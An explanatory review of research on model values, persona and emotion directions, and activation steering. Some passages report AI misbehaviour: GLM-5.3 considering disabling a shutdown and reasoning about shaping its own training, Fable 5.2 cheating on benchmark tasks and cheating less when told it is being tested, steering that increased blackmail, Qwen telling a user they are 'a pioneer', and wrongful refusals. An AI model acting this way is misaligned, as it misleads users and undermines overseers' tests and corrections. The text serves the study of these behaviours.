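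Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed substantially with one another in more than 70,000.

The models differed partly by company. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, Google's Gemini more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Some models also expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others, but with no clear division between companies. The researchers selected the scenarios for these comparisons because the models disagreed on them, so the gaps are probably smaller in everyday use.

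The gaps may arise because each model has its own stable priorities, or because the developers' instructions were unclear. Companies train models to follow a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, and its principles can contradict each other. For example, when a user asks for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal, the principle of assuming good intentions conflicts with the safety rules. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification, so Zhang and colleagues had three other models check the answers of five OpenAI models against it. All five failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. The checkers agreed only about 70% of the time, which suggests that the document is hard to interpret. Where a specification gives no clear answer, a model's choice may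 depend more on accidents of its training than on any drive.

The scenarios could be used to test drive strengths directly. If each of the 3,307 values had a single strength, those 3,307 numbers would determine which value prevails in each of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs. One could estimate the strengths from half of the scenarios and use them to predict the models' choices in the other half. Zhang and colleagues instead used their scores to measure disagreement among models, so their results don't show how well a model's past priorities predict its next choice.

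### Occasional reasoning about training

Some behavior is too rare to affect even a very good average. In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an example involving GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report noticing, in transcripts of standard tests, that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. Nobody had asked it to, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

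The Vietnamese news report *AI Trung Quốc có thể 'giả vờ ngoan' để qua mặt đánh giá* (VnExpress, 2026) describes two cases. In one, GLM-5.3 could have passed a faulty test without answering correctly, but it didn't exploit the fault, on the grounds that a wrong answer might harm the next version of the model. In the other, it considered disabling an automatic shutdown to finish a task, then stopped because this would set a dangerous precedent for future systems.

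A test that recorded only what the model did would count both cases as good behavior. More transcripts wouldn't change that, because what's unusual is the model's reason for acting. Højmark and Newman observe that GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They also note that a model with harmful goals, such as a schemer, could use the same reasoning to keep training from changing those goals.

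Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of a habit, formed during reinforcement learning, of figuring out how tests work and what would earn reward. They recommend searching for it throughout training, because checking only the finished model might be too late.

Not finding such reasoning is weak evidence that it is absent. According to VnExpress, Apollo looked for it in five other models with downloadable weights, across 8,000 runs, and found none. The researchers cautioned that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. If the runs were evenly divided, each model had 1,600, and a model that reasoned this way once in every 1,000 runs would still have about a 20% chance of never doing so.

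### Observation without intervention

Even a complete record of conversations wouldn't show why a model's behavior differs between them. Users choose what to ask, so people who want relationship advice may differ from other users in mood, wording and how much they disclose. Claude's emphasis on healthy boundaries could be a response to any of these differences. To find out which, a researcher would have to change one and keep the others fixed.

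The cause may also lie outside the model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused biology questions much more often than Claude 4 Sonnet did, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute the difference mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic runs alongside Opus, so an observer who inferred that Opus has a stronger drive to avoid harm could be wrong. Repeating the questions with the filter off would show how much of the caution belongs to the model.

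In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks that tempt it to cheat. The model cheated about 10% of the time overall, but this average is misleading because the rate was close to zero on almost every task, and only two tasks produced a substantial number of cheats.

For one task on which the model did cheat, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the line caused the drop unless the drop was due to chance. The two rates form an if-then profile, which peralice obtained by changing the "if". With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days'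 work on one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The experiment still doesn't show what motive leads Fable 5.2 to cheat less. The model may expect somebody to check, or the line may make it clear that the user doesn't want a shortcut. The post's original title called the model paranoid, which fits the first explanation, but peralice became less sure after a reader's comment. Replacing the line with one that forbids shortcuts and doesn't mention a test could help separate the two explanations. If cheating fell just as far, the mention of a benchmark might have worked only by clarifying the task.

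## Directions for traits, emotions and values inside language models

When the prompt mentioned a benchmark, Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it expected a check or because it respected the user's wishes. A researcher who knew the direction for each motive could tell from the model's activations which motive was present. Researchers can now extract such directions easily, but determining what they measure and whether a few of them are enough is harder.

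### Extracting a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and many later studies build on their method. To find a direction for flattery, for example, researchers take these steps:

1. They have a language model write pairs of opposing instructions, such as "tell people what they want to hear" and "give your honest opinion even if it is unwelcome". It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as a request for feedback on a poem.
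2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit the instruction.
4. For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all of the answer's tokens. They then average the flattering answers together and the honest answers together.
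5. They subtract the honest average from the flattering one. The result is the persona vector.

In a simplified example where activations have three entries, the flattering answers average (4, 3, 1) and the honest ones average (1, 3, 5). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 0, −4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8). A new answer with an average activation of (5, 2, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 2, or 1.4. The average projection is 1.6 for the flattering answers and −3.4 for the honest ones, so the new answer looks flattering.

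The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the second entry here, and keeps every difference between them. If the flattering answers are also longer, the direction partly measures length. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) warns that differences in wording, length and structure can strongly influence averages of this kind.

Chen's team extracted directions, called persona vectors, for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humor, from two small open models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied the method to 53 traits, with 40 questions for each. Steering along a persona vector often but not reliably strengthens the trait.

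The same reading along a direction can mean different things depending on which character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that tracks how much a model likes a task. The reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the model acts as its usual assistant, but high for the phishing email when it plays an evil character. A developer using this direction would therefore also need to know which character the model is playing.

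### A map of characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the characters that three open models can play. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, from analyst and tutor to ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

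A judge model separated answers that fully played the role from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. For each group with at least ten answers, the researchers averaged the activations into one vector, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean of all the vectors and ran a principal component analysis.

Four components were enough to reproduce 70% of the variance between the vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' alignment with this component had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models.

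After the first component, the models' components were less alike. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's second component ran from informal roles to systematic ones, and its correlation with the others was below 0.61. Gemma's third component was nearly perpendicular to those of Qwen and Llama. Of these three components, therefore, only the first is common to all three models.

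Lu and colleagues then located each model's usual character by averaging its answers when it had no role to play. This character was within 3% of the end of the range on the first component, but at least 27% from either end on each of the next nine. The first component therefore seemed to measure similarity to the assistant. To measure this similarity directly, they subtracted the average of all the fully played roles from the average of the usual character and called the result the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model, so the angle between them was at most about 45 degrees. Two random directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart.

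Training as an assistant probably didn't create this axis. Lu and colleagues fed the same role-played answers to the base version of Gemma, which Google had trained only to predict text. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. When the researchers steered base models toward the assistant end, the models more often completed the phrase "My job is to" with descriptions of helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

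### Drift in conversation

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see how three models' positions on the Assistant Axis changed. The three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a user was developing a theory of AI sentience, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

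The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, rather than on a slow accumulation, as the word "drift" suggests. A numerical summary of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. In another conversation, a user got Qwen to play a broker of inside information. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, Qwen's position gradually returned to the assistant range. The aggression line in mice differs because activity along it stays where past input left it.

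The position also helps predict harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 2,750 opening turns that combined a role with an unrelated question, and followed each with one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, or 15 to 27% of the variance. Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Far from that end, compliance depended heavily on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon.

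Developers can also use the axis to change a model's behavior. Lu and colleagues set a floor on the projection and, whenever an activation fell below it, added just enough of the axis to bring it back up. They tested this on 1,100 prompts that told Qwen or Llama to adopt a harmful character. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The axis therefore affects behavior that matters for safety, at least in these models, none of which was a frontier or reasoning model. But it is a coarse measure, because a low projection is a warning that the model isn't acting as its usual self but doesn't show what it is now inclined to do.

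### Emotions in Claude and in open models

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the method and repeats it on the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

Claude wrote twelve short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all, without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged these results across its stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. To remove differences unrelated to emotion, they also found the directions in which activations varied most across emotionally neutral conversations, and deleted those directions from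 every vector.

In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. The first ordered the emotions by valence, or how pleasant they are, and the second by arousal, from serene to outraged. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the components' correlations with the ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

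Hollowell's results for Gemma were similar. The two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. The valence axis was stable, but the arousal axis appeared only in the later layers and no longer lined up with the second component when Hollowell repeated the analysis with just the 45 rated emotions.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a similar difference in two other open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the best layer, the correlation for valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma when Gemma had written the stories, but at most 0.21 in either model when Apertus had written them. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that these models barely represent arousal.

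These directions may have nothing to do with a model's own motivation. The base version of Gemma has no assistant character, so its axes show how it represents the feelings of characters in stories. A chatbot also has to track other people's feelings. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. A developer monitoring fear would need to read the right representation, or a frightened user could trigger a false alarm.

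Some of the geometry may also come from vocabulary. A story about fear that never uses the word "afraid" will still contain words associated with fear. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that one can identify the emotion of such stories by averaging fixed word vectors, which ignore context. Hollowell found that Gemma's initial token vectors, before any processing, already correlate at 0.48 with human ratings of valence. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18, so the later layers seem to add more information about arousal.

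Steering provides better evidence that the emotion directions affect behavior. Van der Ben and colleagues recount that steering Claude along these directions changed its preferences and increased misaligned behavior such as blackmail. But steering tests individual directions, so it doesn't show that valence and arousal are enough to predict what Claude will do.

### Traits and impressions of character

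*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's trait directions with how people perceive character. The researchers took 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable, from an online quiz in which volunteers had rated about 2,000 fictional characters. To find the direction for each scale, they had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct play characters from both ends in ten scenarios, then subtracted the average activation for one end from the average for the other.

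Traits that people see as going together also had similar directions in the model. Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, the correlation between the human and model measures was 0.77, and it was still 0.71 without the pairs of near-synonyms.

The first two principal components explained 59% of the variance among the 385 directions (37% and 22%), and the third explained less than 10%. The first component separated traits such as knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy. The second separated warm and kind from cold and cruel. Psychologists found the same two dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of each other decades ago.

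A model that learned from human writing could acquire this structure by learning how people describe others, but its own conduct might not follow it. Geng and colleagues note that they did not test whether the model uses the structure. They did test the directions on new text, using lines of dialogue from 256 characters who were not part of the extraction. They projected the activations for these lines onto the directions, and for the median character, the projections correlated with the human ratings at 0.33 across all the traits.

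The failures occurred with characters who talk differently from how they behave. For example, Aladdin's clever lines made him look studious and disciplined, but people rate him as spontaneous. Someone who projects a chatbot's polite replies onto such directions could similarly misjudge how it behaves.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Personality theories usually leave open which traits should go together, but the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a more exact structure for basic human values, which he arranged in a circle. Neighboring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), support each other. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

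*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether value directions in language models have this structure. With 20 values evenly spaced on the circle, neighbors are 18 degrees apart. The theory predicts that the similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between their values on the circle, which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. If the directions fitted the theory perfectly, they would all lie in one plane, and two numbers would be enough to place any value.

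The researchers collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that reflects a value and one that is neutral. They extracted a direction for each value in several ways, subtracted the average of all 20 directions, and compared the similarities of the 190 pairs with the prediction. The table gives the Spearman correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| How the researchers found the directions | Base model | After instruction tuning |
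|---|---|---|
| Averaging contrasting answers | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Averaging after separating the activations into many simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimizing the direction to change the output (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The optimized directions come from an algorithm that adjusts a direction step by step until adding it makes the model prefer the desired answers. These directions raised the target value about as well as the averaged ones did, but their geometry had almost no relation to the circle. A direction can therefore control a behavior, perhaps by making certain phrases more likely, without representing the value that the behavior is supposed to express.

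The averaged directions have a moderate fit, with a correlation of 0.51. Abootorabi and colleagues report that the probability of a correlation this high arising by chance is below 1 in 10^13, but their calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, which they aren't, because each of the 20 directions appears in 19 pairs. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the traits and checking how often the shuffled data matched as well as the real data. A better reason to trust the result is that it held for a fresh sample of questions and when all the questions and answers were reworded.

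Larger models fitted the circle better than smaller ones in the same family, but more capable models didn't always fit better across families. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened the fit for every method. Developers would therefore need to recheck a map of values after each round of training.

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward one value at a time and measured how the model's choices changed for the 19 others. For example, steering toward achievement should make the model choose answers that express power, a compatible value, more often and answers that express universalism less often. The averaged directions tended to produce this pattern. The optimized directions shifted the target value as intended, but their effects on the other values had little relation to the circle.

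The pattern is relative, because the researchers first subtracted the average effect of steering toward each value and the average change in each value measured. Suppose steering toward achievement raises power by 8 percentage points and universalism by 2, when the expected rise based on these averages is 5 for both. The corrected figures are +3 and −3. Steering raised power, the compatible value, more than universalism, but it didn't make the model care less about universalism. A developer checking whether steering toward achievement would cause harm would also need the uncorrected figures.

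### From few components to few motives

It is tempting to conclude from these studies that a language model has only a few motives. But the number of components depends heavily on what the researchers chose to sample:

| Source | Model | Vectors | Components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, roles | Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 70% |
| Lu and colleagues, roles | Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 70% |
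| Lu and colleagues, traits | Llama 3.3 70B | 240 | 7 | 70% |
| Geng and colleagues, traits | Qwen 2.5 7B | 385 | 2 | 59% |
| Hollowell, emotions | Gemma 2 27B (base) | 171 | 3 | 52% |

In the same Llama model, the count fell from 19 to 7 when Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 traits. The leading axis also changes meaning from set to set. It separates assistants from fantastical characters among roles, pleasant from unpleasant among emotions, and competent from incompetent among Geng's traits.

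The choice of roles can change how many axes it takes to capture 70% of the variance, even when the model stays the same. Suppose characters can differ along ten perpendicular axes. If the roles on a list vary equally along all ten, it takes seven axes to reach 70%. Suppose adding wizards, ghosts and dragons then triples the spread along the axis from ordinary to fantastical. That axis now has a variance of 9 and the other nine have 1 each, so it holds 50% of the total, and five axes hold 72%. If the spread were five times the original instead, that axis alone would hold 74%.

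Small samples also make the first components look more important. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that two components explained 55 to 75% of the variance among six emotion vectors. Six vectors can vary in only five dimensions once their mean is removed, so two components would account for 40% even if the variance were spread evenly across those dimensions.

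Averaging also cancels out most of what distinguishes one answer from another, because a role vector combines up to 1,200 answers. The average then depends mainly on the role, much as Epstein's averages over many days depended mainly on the trait. The persona components therefore describe average characters well but single responses much less well. When Lu and colleagues measured activations on 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance.

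Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variance concerns the content and grammar of the response, which a description of motives can leave out, so two thirds or more of the model's motivation isn't necessarily missing. But the missing part could also contain something decisive. In mice, the direction that best separated attack from sniffing held only 0.3% of the variance.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for a single trait and found that those behind a model's self-description differed from those behind its decisions. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters completed two gambling tasks. In one, the model chooses how many cards to turn over before a bad card ends the round. In the other, it chooses how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The models also filled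 in a personality questionnaire and one on willingness to take risks.

The researchers extracted some directions from descriptions of people, such as a thrill seeker or an outgoing and imaginative person, and others from the model's own choices in the tasks. They added each direction to the activations while the model answered the questionnaires and, separately, while it gambled. They counted an effect if it was clearly larger than that of random directions. The directions from descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the gambling in none of 40. The directions from choices changed the gambling in all 16 combinations and had little effect on the questionnaires.

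The two kinds of direction were nearly perpendicular. Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse, by adding one direction of each kind with opposite signs. This worked for 69 to 89% of the combinations they tried.

In these models, a risk-taking direction extracted from descriptions was clear and changed how the model describes itself, but it had no detectable effect on gambling. A developer who found only this direction might mistake it for the strength of a drive toward risk. Directions extracted from the models' choices do affect gambling, but they don't represent a general drive toward risk either, because a direction from one task kept only about 7% of its effect on the other task.

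## What happens when those directions are pushed

Researchers test whether a direction influences a model's behavior by shifting the model's activations along it and observing what the model does. The laser experiments in mice similarly moved neural activity along a line.

### The steering formula

To steer a model, researchers replace the activation a at some layer with

a′ = a + λv

Here v is the direction and λ is the strength of the push. A negative λ pushes the opposite way. In the earlier flattery example, v was (0.6, 0, −0.8), and an answer with activation (5, 2, 2) had a projection of 1.4. A push of strength 3 changes the activation to (6.8, 2, −0.4) and the projection to 4.4. The later layers then use the new activation as if the network had computed it.

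The formula raises the projection by exactly 3 for any input, but behavior may not change by a fixed amount. Researchers usually check this with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. The model computes a score for each answer before choosing, and m is the difference between the two scores. In the softmax rule, m plays the same role as the difference between two actions' totals in the weighted sum of drives.

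Suppose each unit of λ adds 0.8 to m, whatever the question. With λ at 1.5, a model that gave the trait answer half the time would give it 77% of the time, and one that gave it 12% of the time would give it 31%. Steering would then be equivalent to raising the strength of a drive. This requires the same push to have the same effect on m for every input, and that effect to grow smoothly with the strength of the push. Even when steering works, the effect grows smoothly only up to a point, since very strong pushes can make a model's writing worse.

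### A network that looks for cheese

Some of the early evidence came from a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. In its training mazes, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had a drive toward each. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction from three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. This fits shard theory, in which the sight of nearby cheese could activate the cheese drive.

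The researchers found a cheese direction by recording the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese and taking the difference. They subtracted this direction from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

Adding the direction did not change how often the network went for the cheese. If the direction measured the strength of a drive, adding it should have made the network go for the cheese more often. The starting probability was 0.81, so it could have risen.

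A likely explanation is that the direction represents where the cheese is rather than how strongly it attracts the network. Subtracting the direction removes that information, while adding it repeats information the network already has. In line with this, a direction from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the direction had the same effect as removing the cheese, though in a few it did not. Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation, one of 32,768 at that layer, which corresponded to a particular place in the maze. The mouse often went there, but less reliably when the place was far from its usual route to the corner.

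The researchers also made a direction for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the path reached further up. Adding this direction made the network head for the corner more often, but subtracting it had no effect, which is the reverse of what happened with the cheese. In both cases, someone who tried only the change that worked could easily have concluded that they had found a drive, so a test of a drive's strength needs to include both adding and subtracting the direction.

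### Pushes that go the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to show how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. They took 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as accepting correction or preferring an immediate reward. For each set, they extracted a direction by comparing the answers that show the behavior with those that don't. They then steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B along it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the values of m. They called the line's slope steerability.

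Within every set, the slope varied widely from question to question, and for some questions it was negative, meaning the push made the desired answer less likely. In several sets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes. A change in drive strength can't produce negative slopes, because in the weighted sum, strengthening a drive can only raise the probability of the answer that serves it better.

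An average slope can easily hide the questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. If the slope is 2 for 60% of the questions and −1 for the other 40%, the average is 0.8, and a developer who looked only at the average would think that steering worked.

The format of the answers accounted for some of the variation in steering. Tan and colleagues had labeled the desired answer A in half of the training questions and B in the other half, which should have kept the labels from affecting the direction. But the models were still easier to steer toward one label than the other. The favored label was B for questions about accepting correction and A for a set about self-awareness. This bias explained much of the variation in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

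The directions transferred fairly well to new prompts. When the researchers added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, sets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer, though steering was somewhat weaker on average. Transfer was best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback because developers usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

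A push might fail for at least three reasons. The researchers may have estimated the direction badly. The model may represent the trait along a curve or in several dimensions, so that no single direction is right for every input. Or the direction may accurately indicate the trait, but the model's decisions don't depend on that signal. Better training data could correct a bad estimate, but it wouldn't help in this last case.

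### What reliable directions have in common

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the question sets used to extract directions. It covered 36 sets in Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, but the share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

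Disagreement among the training examples is one warning sign that a set may be hard to steer. Each training question gives its own difference between two activations, and the steering direction is the average of these differences. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel out and the average is short. If the individual differences have the same length, their typical cosine similarity with the average is the average's length divided by theirs. In the sets that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as the average, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, so even there the average was only a rough guide to any one question. In the hardest sets they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to an angle of over 75 degrees.

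Poor separation between the two kinds of answer is another warning sign. Suppose we project all the training activations onto the direction, and the two kinds have average projections of 1 and −1. The two groups barely overlap if the projections within each have a standard deviation of 0.5, but they overlap heavily if it is 2. With that much overlap, a push that moves one activation into the other group will leave many others on the wrong side. Sets with better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

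Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They divided the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, which corresponds to 48 to 67% of the variance. Across all the models, the correlation was still 0.74 whether they adjusted for differences between question sets or between layers. Before trying to steer a model, a developer can therefore estimate fairly well which traits will respond, at least on average and for multiple-choice questions.

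The authors suspected that separation matters because it indicates how well the extraction recovered the true direction. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they tested this on artificial activations generated from a known direction plus a random selection of interfering features. The separation ratio correlated strongly with how close the extracted direction was to the true one (ρ = 0.91), much more weakly with the number of interfering features (ρ = −0.33), and not at all with how much the features overlapped.

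This makes bad estimates a plausible cause of unreliable steering, but the artificial data can't show that they are the usual cause. The researchers put a true direction into every artificial activation. A real trait with no single direction would also show poor separation.

Collecting more examples probably wouldn't help much. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the direction from 150 pairs of answers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs in most sets. Most of the estimates were therefore stable, even in sets where steering worked badly. A stable estimate can still be wrong, for example if it mixes the trait with a preference for the letter B.

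The same study tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the individual differences agree better, but no version steered clearly better than the others, and each moved 29 to 43% of the test questions the wrong way. So although agreement is a good sign of which behaviors are easy to steer, a developer can't make a behavior easy to steer just by writing prompts that increase it.

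### When a straight push leaves the path

A perfectly estimated direction can also push some inputs the wrong way. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives an example. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day is five days after Sunday, its activations for the seven possible answers lie roughly on a circle, in the order of the week.

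Suppose the circle is perfect, with a radius of 1 and the days evenly spaced. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), so the push from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Friday is on the far side, at (−0.90, −0.43). The same push moves it to (−1.28, 0.35), which is off the circle and closest to Thursday, one day earlier instead of one day later.

Goodfire compared two routes from Monday to Friday in the real model. Pushing in a straight line made the model predict words that weren't days. Following the curve moved the probability smoothly from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday.

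The company found similar curves for months, letters and ages. People already know the order of all three, which makes the curves easy to find. A researcher who suspects that caution or flattery lies on a curve would first have to discover the curve's shape, and would need more than one number to specify which way to push.

### One refusal knob and many refusals

A single number can describe one side of a behavior well and leave out another, and refusal is an example. Earlier researchers had found a direction that makes a model refuse more when they strengthen it. But models refuse for many reasons. A request may be dangerous, leave out necessary information, or assume that the model has a body.

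In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Ten sets covered different reasons to decline, and the other contained harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each direction, they used 32 prompts of the relevant kind and 32 harmless ones. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for dangerous or inappropriate requests were closer to each other than to the directions for unclear or impossible requests.

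The researchers then strengthened each direction in three models and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which the models should have refused. They had chosen the prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. The table gives the results for five of the directions, with the refusal rate for prompts that deserved refusal followed by the rate for harmless ones:

| Direction taken from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
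|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Requests the model can't carry out | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |

The two rates rose together in almost every case. Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of prompts that a model handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% before steering. Strengthening any of the directions made the models more likely to refuse, but no better at telling which requests they should refuse.

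These results somewhat exaggerate the similarity between the directions. At the strengths in the table, the models refused nearly everything, and any two pushes that strong would look alike. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker pushes and found broadly the same trade-off, although the directions for unclear or impossible requests took effect a little more gradually. In Qwen, however, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate.

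A shared component would explain how such different directions can have the same effect. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular and equally long. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what the researchers found, and pushing activations along any one direction would also push them along the shared part with 71% of the strength. The researchers found some support for this when they separated the activations into many simpler features. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few.

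The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made the models refuse by saying that they are not people, and the one from incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion. Some of the safety directions produced moral judgments, while others produced warnings about harm or illegality.

One number therefore describes fairly well how ready these models are to refuse, but not why they refuse or what they say. This matters to users, because someone who forgot to attach a file needs to hear that the file is missing, not that the request is unethical. Directions with quite different geometry can have similar effects on the behavior the researchers count, as in the test of Schwartz's circle of values. These three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate the different kinds of refusal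 more clearly.

### Readable signals that decisions don't use

Pushing refusal directions changes whether the model refuses. In gambling, some directions that can be used to detect a relevant fact or trait accurately have almost no effect on the model's bets when pushed.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the human tendency to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a drop in the price of a share they still own, and less risk after settling the loss by selling. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and used these pairs to extract a direction running from "open" to "settled" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

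The settled version had the higher projection onto the resulting direction in 91% of 756 validation pairs, and in 26 of 28 pairs that a different language model had written. The figure was 81% for the scenarios that asked for a bet or an investment decision.

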